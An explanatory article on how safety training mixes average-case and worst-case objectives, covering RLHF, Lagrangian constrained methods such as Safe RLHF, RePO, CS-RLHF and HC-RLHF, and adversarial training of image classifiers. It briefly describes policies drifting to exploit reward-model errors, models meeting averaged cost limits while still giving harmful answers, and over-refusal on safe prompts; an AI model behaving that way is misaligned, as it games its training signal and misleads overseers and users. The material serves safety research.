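# Combining average-case and worst-case safety objectives in one training signal

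## What average-case and worst-case safety objectives are

Developers can make a machine-learning model safer by training it to reduce a loss, a number that measures harm. An average-case objective uses the expected loss over a distribution of situations, so a failure counts in proportion to how often it happens. A worst-case objective depends on the largest loss over a stated set of situations, however rare the worst one is. Many training methods combine the two, including methods for image classifiers, agents that learn by trial and error, and the language models behind chatbots.

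### Loss, reward and safety cost

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For an image classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "cat" to pictures, the loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable parameters changed a little. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of examples and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss is a sum of several terms, each term influences the model only through its share of the gradient, so a term with a very small gradient has almost no effect.

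In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a score for the result, called the reward. Training adjusts the model to increase this score. The policy is the rule the model uses to pick its actions, usually with some randomness. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. A safety cost measures how harmful an outcome is, with higher numbers meaning more harm. Developers can subtract it from the reward or limit it separately.

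The best-known way to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x; the larger the gap between two scores, the more probable it is that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. In the last stage, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

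E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

E is the expectation over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution of responses has drifted from that of a reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. A textbook with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and without the penalty the policy may drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors, as both Liu and colleagues and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explain.

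Both terms of the formula are expectations, so standard RLHF is an average-case method. A harmful response that occurs once in a million draws contributes only a millionth of its penalty to the total. The KL term also does little to prevent such responses, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model, including that model's rare bad behaviour.

### Two policies

Suppose a developer collects 100 responses from each of two policies. Policy A gives 99 responses with cost 0 and one with cost 50. Policy B gives 100 responses, each with cost 1.

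| | Mean cost | Average of the worst five | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Policy B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only A is acceptable under a limit of 0.6 on the mean, and only B under a limit of 5 on the maximum. In the mean, one response of cost 50 counts the same as fifty responses of cost 1, which may be fair if the costs stand for minutes of a user's wasted time. But if the response of cost 50 contains working instructions for a weapon, the 99 harmless responses do little to make up for it.

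An obvious compromise is to score each policy by (1 − w) times its mean plus w times its maximum, where w is the mixing weight. Policy B scores 1 whatever w is. Policy A scores 0.5 + 49.5w, which equals 1 when w is 0.5/49.5, or about 0.01, so the combined score favors A below that weight and B above it. A developer who sets w to 0.05 as a modest allowance for the worst case is in practice choosing by the maximum, because it contributes 2.5 to A's score at that weight and the mean contributes only 0.475.

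This is a small example of swamping, in which one term supplies nearly all of the training gradient and the other has almost no effect. (Scores are not gradients, but a term on a much larger scale will often have much larger gradients too.) The weight at which the preference flips, 0.01, also depends heavily on the units. If the developer first divides both maxima by 50, the preference flips at about 0.34 instead, even though the policies and responses are the same.

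### What "worst" ranges over

A worst case is always the worst of some set, and researchers in different fields use different sets. For image classifiers, the set usually consists of small changes to the input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines both objectives. The average-case objective is E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], the loss ℓ of classifier h on image x with true label y, averaged over the data. The adversarial objective is E[ max ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over every allowed change δ to the image. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, even this "worst-case" training averages over images, and the average loss can be low even if the model fails badly on a few of them.

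Robey and colleagues criticise both objectives. Imperceptible changes to an image can fool classifiers produced by ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, requires a maximisation that is hard to solve for neural networks, and on some problems needs arbitrarily many examples. Their alternative ignores a small fraction of the possible changes to each image and minimises the largest loss over the rest. When tested for robustness to 99% of the allowed changes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it beat every method they compared it with by six percentage points.

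For a language model, the worst case can mean the worst prompt or the worst response to a given prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures based on a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows some unwanted behaviour. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each of the n prompts once. If every prompt had an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk would also be one in a million, but the aggregate risk over a million prompts would be 63%.

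In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice matters in real models. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, none worded to defeat safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% drew at least one. Qwen2.5-7B went from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, so the two models tied on the single-response test but differed by about 10 percentage points under repeated sampling. Rewording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.00000013 to 0.28 under the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases. The problem extends beyond harmful requests. *Quantifying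 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports severe resource consumption, which ordinary prompts rarely trigger, in ten open-weight and two frontier models.

A maximum over all possible responses can't be used to train a language model. The model gives every string of text some probability, however small, so the worst possible response is the same under nearly any policy and no gradient can make it less bad. Developers have to take the maximum over a finite sample or average over a worst fraction of responses. A finite sample can miss rare bad responses. Ten random responses from policy A, for example, will leave out the one with a cost of 50 about nine times in ten. The maximum also tends to rise as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that this rise is predictable enough to forecast. Using 900 prompts, they predicted the risk at 90,000 prompts to within a factor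 of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

Other methods take the worst case over groups of data. The developer splits the data by, say, language or type of user, computes the mean loss in each group, and minimises the highest of these means. In reinforcement learning, the worst case is often over environments instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which the developer knows only a set of plausible transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state to another. A policy's score is its expected return in the environment where that return is lowest. This objective averages first and then takes the worst case, the reverse of the order used for the classifier. If policy A produces its one bad response in a hundred in every environment, its worst expected cost is still 0.5, and training against the worst environment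 penalises it no more than training on the plain mean does.

### Ways of combining them

A weighted sum adds the two objectives with weights 1 − w and w. A constraint minimises one objective subject to a limit on the other, and developers often enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises for as long as the policy breaks the limit. A tail average, usually conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. An ambiguity set is a collection of data distributions or environments. Training minimises the expected loss under the worst of them, so a larger set makes the model more cautious.

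These devices can rank the same policies differently. Under a tail average, A and B tie at α = 0.5, because the worst 50 of A's responses have a mean cost of 1, and B ranks higher at any smaller fraction. The idea of adding a worst-case term to an average also appears outside machine learning. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adapts a method from industrial quality control that adds a mean of satisfaction scores, the "common interest", to the lowest weighted score, the "minority interest".

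### The Pareto front and the limits of weighted sums

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy improves on it in one objective without being worse in another. The results of all such policies make up the Pareto front. Policies A and B are both on it, since A has the lower mean and B the lower maximum. A policy with a mean of 1.2 and a maximum of 3 would not be, because B has a lower mean and a lower maximum.

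Grand-Clément proves, for expected returns in several environments, that maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always yields a Pareto-optimal policy. But a Pareto-optimal policy can be one that no weighted sum selects. Suppose a policy C gives 98 responses of cost 0 and two of cost 35, for a mean of 0.7 and a maximum of 35. Neither A nor B beats C on both objectives, so C is Pareto optimal, and a developer might well want it. Its weighted score is 0.7 + 34.3w, which beats A only if w is above 0.013 and B only if w is below 0.009, so no weight makes C the best of the three.

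Plotting each policy as a point, with mean cost on one axis and maximum cost on the other, shows why. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and minimising the score slides that line towards the origin until it touches the last available point. On a convex front, which bulges towards the origin, every point is the last one touched for some slope of the line. But policy C lies above the straight line from A to B, which passes through a maximum of 30.4 at a mean of 0.7, so the sliding line always reaches A or B last.

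The classic treatment of this weakness is *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). *GaussianPSL* (2025) cites it, among others, for the result that a weighted sum finds only the convex part of a front. If the whole front is concave, a weighted sum finds only the two ends, according to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*. Trying more weights does not fix this, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) points out for engineering design.

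A constraint can select C, which has the lowest mean of any policy whose maximum is at most 40. But a limit may rule out every policy, as a maximum of 0.5 would here. Tchebycheff weighting can also select C. It scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, so lower scores are better. If the ideal point is a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 1, with weights of 0.99 on the mean and 0.01 on the maximum, A scores 0.49, B scores 0.495, and C has the lowest score, 0.34. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses this method to improve the software around AI agents, cautions that the advantage matters only where the objectives conflict. In one of its searches, a single design was best on both.

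Whether a front has dents depends partly on what "worst" ranges over. If every objective is an expected return, a policy that chooses at random between two others gets a weighted average of their results, which fills in the dents. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) both rely on this. Grand-Clément shows that it holds even across environments with different dynamics, provided the policy can use its whole history. However, finding the best policy for an equally weighted sum of returns in two such environments is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Random choice doesn't average the objectives in this way when one of them is a maximum over responses. If A answers 60% of the time and B 40%, chosen at random before each response, the mean is 0.7, the same as C's, but the maximum stays at 50, so the mixture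 is worse than A on the mean and no better on the maximum.

Even on a convex front, the weight can give poor control over the trade-off. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, study reinforcement learning with two rewards and a KL penalty of the kind used in RLHF. Under their conditions, every Pareto-optimal point can be reached with some weight, but equal steps in the weight move the solution a long way in some parts of the front and hardly at all in others. Policies A and B are an extreme case, since only w = 0 selects A among the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

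An objective that counts only the worst case can score two policies equally even when one is better. In a two-environment example from Grand-Clément, the best guaranteed return is 1. One policy earns 1 in both environments, and another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so both achieve that guarantee. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total return selects the second one without lowering the guaranteed return. This is a reason to keep some average-case term, even for a developer who cares mainly about the worst case.

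## Limiting expected cost with a Lagrange multiplier

Researchers who train for helpfulness under a safety constraint commonly limit the expected cost, so the safety objective is also an average-case one. For language models, researchers first formulated a worst-case objective that limited the cost of every response, but they could not train against it, so they limited the mean cost instead.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

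A Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward at each step. The constrained version, which goes back to the mathematician Eitan Altman, adds a cost at each step and a limit d on the total. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the problem as

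maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, both with later steps discounted. For a robot, the cost might be 1 whenever it touches a hazard. A chatbot that answers one prompt gets one reward and one cost for the whole response, so J_C is simply its mean cost.

The Lagrangian turns the two quantities into one:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

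Training adjusts the policy to maximise L and the multiplier λ to minimise it. When the policy's expected cost is above the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises. When the expected cost is below the limit, a smaller λ lowers L, so λ falls until it reaches zero. For the current value of λ, the policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out what λ does when the objective also contains the KL penalty of RLHF. For a fixed λ, the best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

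π_ref(y|x) · exp( ( r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y) ) / β ).

A higher λ makes costly responses rarer but never impossible. This policy's expected cost falls or stays level as λ rises, so the researchers could find the best λ by repeatedly halving the search range on a small set of prompts, without retraining the model. They call λ a shadow price for harm. The expected cost equals the limit whenever the best λ is above zero. If the policy trained on reward alone already meets the limit, the best λ is zero and the cost model has no influence on the policy.

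### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to build a constraint of this kind into RLHF. They started from a problem with human labels. When a model is asked how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so a person who has to pick a single "better" response must settle the trade-off alone. Dai and colleagues instead had 70 crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined preference.

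The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a separate cost model. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the cost model's loss has extra terms that push scores above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for those labelled harmless.

The constraint the researchers wanted was C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, they limited the expectation of C instead. The limit was 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two. (Their paper writes d with the opposite sign; here d is always the limit itself.)

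### One training step

In each training step, the current model generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model and the cost model each give every finished response one score. The KL penalty applies at every token (a word or word fragment), and Dai and colleagues subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost. From the resulting rewards and costs, the algorithm estimates two advantages for each token, A_r for reward and A_c for cost, which measure how far the outcome was above or below what the model would usually get from that point.

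The model's parameters then move in the direction that makes tokens with a high combined advantage more likely. Leaving aside a clipping rule that keeps each move small, the combined signal is

( A_r − λ·A_c ) / ( 1 + λ ).

The division keeps the size of the step roughly constant when λ is large. An additional loss on ordinary instruction data helps preserve the model's general abilities. The step ends by updating λ from a moving average of the cost scores.

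The simplest rule for that update is λ ← max(0, λ + η·(cost − d)), where η is a step size. Suppose η is 0.5, d is 0, λ starts at 0, and four successive batches have mean costs of 2, 1, −1 and −3.

| Batch | Mean cost | New λ | Share of cost in the signal, λ/(1+λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

After the fourth batch, the safety term has disappeared, and the next update trains on reward alone. A batch with a mean cost of −3 can still contain harmful responses, but nothing in that update discourages them. The safety term returns only when the mean cost rises above the limit again, and until then reward alone determines every update.

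Dai and colleagues used a different rule, which adds α·λ·(cost − d) to the logarithm of λ. Under this rule λ never reaches zero, but its changes shrink as it does, so a small multiplier recovers slowly. With α at 0.04, their setting in the later rounds, and a mean cost 2 above the limit, λ would take about 1,200 updates to climb from 0.01 to 1, compared with 13 under the simple rule with the same step size.

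### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained it in three rounds, each with fresh preference data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In Elo ratings, which are derived from pairwise comparisons, the final model scored 364 points above the original on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness when humans were the judges, and 245 and 268 points above it when GPT-4 was the judge.

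The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round onwards researchers also attacked the model by hand and added the successful prompts to the training data. A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained on reward minus ν times cost for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original. At 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, one objective improved at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

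### Lag, overshoot and PID control

The multiplier in the simple rule is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control, so it depends more on the cost's history than on its present value. In the table, λ still rises between the first and second batches even though the cost halves. By the third batch the policy is under the limit, but λ is as high as it was after the first violation. It keeps pushing the cost down to well below the limit, which is the overshoot. Then λ collapses, optimizing for reward raises the cost again, and the cycle can repeat. Stooke and colleagues observed such cycles in simulated robots, with λ about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. If a robot learns in the real world, every peak means actual collisions, while for a chatbot the danger is that training stops at a bad point in the cycle.

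A larger step size shortens the lag. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots must reach goals without touching hazards, this did shrink the oscillations, but it also lowered the reward, because λ then swung between extremes. Stooke and colleagues proposed a PID controller instead, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

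Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The developer sets the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_I at 0.5 and K_D at 0, the four batches in the table would give λ values of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0. Compared with the simple rule, λ is twice as large after the first violation and half as large by the third batch. The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is rising but still under the limit.

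In all four Safety Gym tasks examined in detail, the proportional term reduced the total violation over a wide range of values of the integral gain K_I. On one task with a four-legged robot, adding this term produced combinations of high reward and low violation that integral control alone did not reach at any setting. On another task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

However, a method that steadies the mean cost can still have a worse tail. *Saute RL* (2022) gives the distribution of costs during training on the simulated task Car Goal. An agent trained without any constraint had a mean cost of 19.88 and a 99th percentile of 68.02. A standard Lagrangian method lowered these to 16.65 and 64.07. The PID version had the lowest mean of the three, 13.72, but the highest 99th percentile, 83.00. A variant that constrained CVaR instead of the mean had a 99th percentile of 39.00.

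### Getting the last model to converge

PID control is a practical fix for oscillation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) seeks a guarantee that the last policy produced in training converges. The usual theory of these methods covers only the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last one. Averaging the parameters of many large networks would not give them the average policy, because the resulting network does not behave like the average of the originals.

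A two-variable problem shows how the last step can go wrong. One player picks x to maximise xy, the other picks y to minimise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, x becomes x + 0.1y and y becomes y − 0.1x. The point (x, y) then circles the solution and drifts outwards, ending up 64% further away after 100 steps. Constrained RLHF is less extreme because the KL term pulls the policy towards a single optimum. But the Lagrangian is still linear in λ, so the usual guarantee does not extend to the last policy.

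The optimistic primal-dual method takes a trial step before each real one. It computes a trial policy using the previous trial multiplier, and a trial multiplier using the previous trial policy. It then takes the real steps from the original starting point, updating the policy with the new trial multiplier and the multiplier with the new trial policy. Each real update therefore uses an estimate of the other variable's next value. In the two-number problem, with the same step size, the point spirals inwards and is about 40% closer to the solution after 100 steps.

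Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), all rewards are bounded, and the reference model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. This result also requires that the algorithm can choose any distribution over responses and solve each update exactly. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. In both cases, the optimum is the best policy under a limit on expected cost, regardless of how bad its rare responses are.

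### How safe responses offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the central weakness of limits on expected cost "safety compensation". In their example, a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are harmful. With those two costs, the model could give harmful responses two thirds of the time and still meet the limit, because the mean would be zero.

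Harmless responses here have negative costs, so they cancel out the harmful one. This is worse than the problem with policy A in the previous section, where harmless responses cost 0 and could only dilute the harmful one. The cost model's training sets no lower bound on scores, and lowering a refusal's score from −10 to −12 earns the same credit as lowering a harmful response's score from 5 to 3. A model can therefore meet the limit by becoming more cautious where it was already safe, which can produce over-refusal on some prompts and leave harmful answers on others.

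To test whether this happens in practice, Peng and colleagues took a model with a mean cost below zero, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost limit did not make it any safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. In the two-prompt example, the mean becomes 2.5, because the very safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. RePO trains the model on reward alone for responses with a cost of zero or less, and on reward minus λ times cost for the others. The penalty weight λ never decreases, but it has a cap.

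The table gives their results for two small models. They scored the responses with the same cost model they used in training, so GPT-4's verdicts, on a different set of prompts, are the more independent check.

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
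| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

After Safe RLHF, the average cost of Alpaca-7B's responses was 12.5 points under the limit, but 9.4% of them still exceeded it, as did almost a quarter of Llama3.2-3B's. RePO left fewer unsafe responses and kept the average reward at or above that of the starting models, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it for both. Some of the improvement on Llama3.2-3B may come from the much lower mean cost, since RePO shifted the whole distribution, not just its upper part.

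RePO still averages costs, though. The costs of policies A and B are never negative, so rectifying them changes nothing, and A still scores better despite its single response of cost 50.

### A fixed penalty on the mean

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectifier but put it in a different place. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

J(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

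with a λ that stays fixed throughout training. The maximum is outside the expectation, so costs are averaged first and rectified afterwards. Peng's two responses have a mean of −2.5 and incur no penalty at all. The researchers are open about this: their objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)", and they argue that a limit on every response would make the optimisation brittle.

The fixed penalty does remove the lag. On the four batches in the earlier table, the weight on cost would be λ, λ, 0 and 0. The weight is at full strength from the first violation and drops to zero as soon as the mean falls below the limit, one batch earlier than under the simple rule.

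The guarantee behind the name also concerns the mean cost. If rewards are at most R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the cost limit by at most ε on average. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee requires a λ of at least 100. The proof assumes that the best constrained policy has a non-negative expected reward. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the same argument needs twice the λ. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate λ by trial in their experiments. At λ = 30, every response scored as safe, but many scored poorly on helpfulness.

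Their new cost model probably does more to prevent compensation than the penalty does. They trained it on safe or unsafe labels, and it outputs a probability of harm. No response can score below 0, which limits how much a safe response can offset a harmful one. If the mean cost is 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or higher. The same would be true with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

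Pandit and colleagues give other reasons for the change. Rankings force a cost model to score one of two harmless responses as worse, which can push that response's score above zero. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words even in harmless answers. On 1,000 labelled examples from the Safe RLHF data, that model flagged 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Their own model, trained on the same data for this comparison, flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. The older model's accuracy was therefore about 58%, far below the figure of about 86% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data.

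To separate the two changes, the researchers trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators judged the following shares of responses safe:

| | Lagrangian objective | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| CS-RLHF cost model | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The new objective alone added 6.3 percentage points and the new cost model alone 11.3, but together they added 29.6. The fixed penalty evidently helps much more when the cost scores are accurate. The test prompts and the cost model's training data both came from the researchers' own curated collection, so the gap may be smaller on other prompts.

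In a larger comparison, people judged pairs of responses to 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF by 677 to 455 on harmlessness and by 602 to 503 on helpfulness. It beat SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other without reinforcement learning, by only 554 to 509 on harmlessness. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, CS-RLHF's own cost model classified these responses, so this result is weaker evidence than the human comparisons.

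### A confidence bound on the mean

All these methods estimate the expected cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the constraint applies to the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which makes it deliberately pessimistic. Afterwards the model faces a test on m prompts that played no part in training. The developer computes an upper confidence bound,

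mean cost + t · s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The probability of returning a model whose true expected cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, which the developer chooses. This bound requires that the test samples are independent and that their mean is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. It also requires that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and the researchers acknowledge that adversarial users may not.

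The upper bound accounts for error in estimating the mean cost, but it does little to limit rare, high-cost responses. Suppose the test has 4,000 responses, of which 98% have a cost of −5 and 2% have a cost of 20. The mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 3.5. With δ at 0.1, t is about 1.28 and the margin is 0.07, so the upper bound is −4.43. The model passes comfortably even though 80 of the responses are seriously harmful. A larger test would shrink the margin further.

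The standard deviation in the training constraint does slightly more, because it penalises costs far from the mean in both directions. This discourages harmful responses and the extremely safe ones that offset them. But its weight depends on the sizes of the batch and the test set, not on how much harm a bad response would do.

The limit is also hard to interpret because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the extra terms that Dai and colleagues used. Adding the same number to every score would leave that training loss unchanged, so the rankings do not fix zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. The guarantee holds for the scores, but it is uncertain how it translates into actual harm.

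In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ at 0.1, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. Even if the runs were independent, that would only rule out failure rates above about 10% at 95% confidence. They also trained Llama3.2-3B at five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 and −12. With only one run per limit, some of that difference could be chance.

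These experiments assessed safety without human judges, using the trained cost model to check whether a model met its limit and GPT-4 to compare responses. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's version of Llama3.2-3B less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's version more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

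## Adding an adversarial loss to the ordinary loss in classifiers

A limit on expected cost can miss rare failures. Researchers who work on image classifiers often take a more direct approach, searching for failures during training and training on the ones they find. The loss on these failures is called an adversarial loss, and developers can use it alone or combine it with the ordinary loss on unaltered ("clean") images.

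### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the adversarial objective, E[ max ℓ(x + δ, y) ], as two nested problems. The inner problem is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images. Usually δ may change each pixel value by at most ε. A common choice of ε on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

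For each batch, the algorithm attacks the images with projected gradient descent (PGD). It first moves every image to a random point within the allowed range. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change larger than ε. After several such steps (seven on CIFAR-10), it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's parameters at the attacked images and updates the parameters as usual.

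Danskin's theorem justifies that last step when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for the networks Mądry and colleagues trained, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. Isolated worse perturbations could still exist, but gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding them.

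Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack, was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. A longer search found more failures, so any robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper limit on the true figure. (Certified bounds, the subject of the next section, limit it from the other side.)

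Training on the worst case alone can also fail completely. Some small networks that ordinary training could make accurate learned to give every image the same label. That label is wrong for most images, but perturbing an image can't change the network's answer.

### A weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss

The simplest mixture is

(1 − w) · ℓ(x, y) + w · max ℓ(x + δ, y).

The first term rewards the right label on the clean image, and the second rewards the right label on the worst perturbed version. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations, so the worst loss is never below the clean loss. The first term would therefore be unnecessary if the classifier could drive the second to zero, but it matters when the classifier can't.

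Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tried w = 0.5 by using batches of half clean and half attacked images. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data and ε | Clean images only | Half and half | Attacked images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |
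| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% / 0.99% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% / 0.00% | 99.17% / 89.51% | 97.37% / 89.92% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% / 29.45% | 99.43% / 95.29% | 99.36% / 95.05% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mixing in clean images raised clean accuracy by 5.15 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.37, which is close to an even trade. The tradeoff was much better on MNIST at 0.3, where clean accuracy rose by 1.80 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.41. In the last row, the mixture beat both single objectives on both measures, but it beat training on attacked images alone by at most a quarter of a point, which could be chance.

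### TRADES

A method called TRADES changes what the second term measures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images it gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push them across. TRADES has one term for each part:

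ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max D( f(x), f(x + δ) ),

where f(x) is the classifier's prediction and D measures how far the prediction on the perturbed image diverges from the prediction on the clean one. (This β has nothing to do with the KL weight in RLHF, and the original paper writes it as 1/λ.)

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second term does not use the label. It rewards giving the same prediction everywhere within ε of the image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the second term rewards it for calling every nearby image a dog too, and only the first term trains it to predict "cat". The adversarial loss in the weighted sum would train it to predict "cat" on the perturbed images as well.

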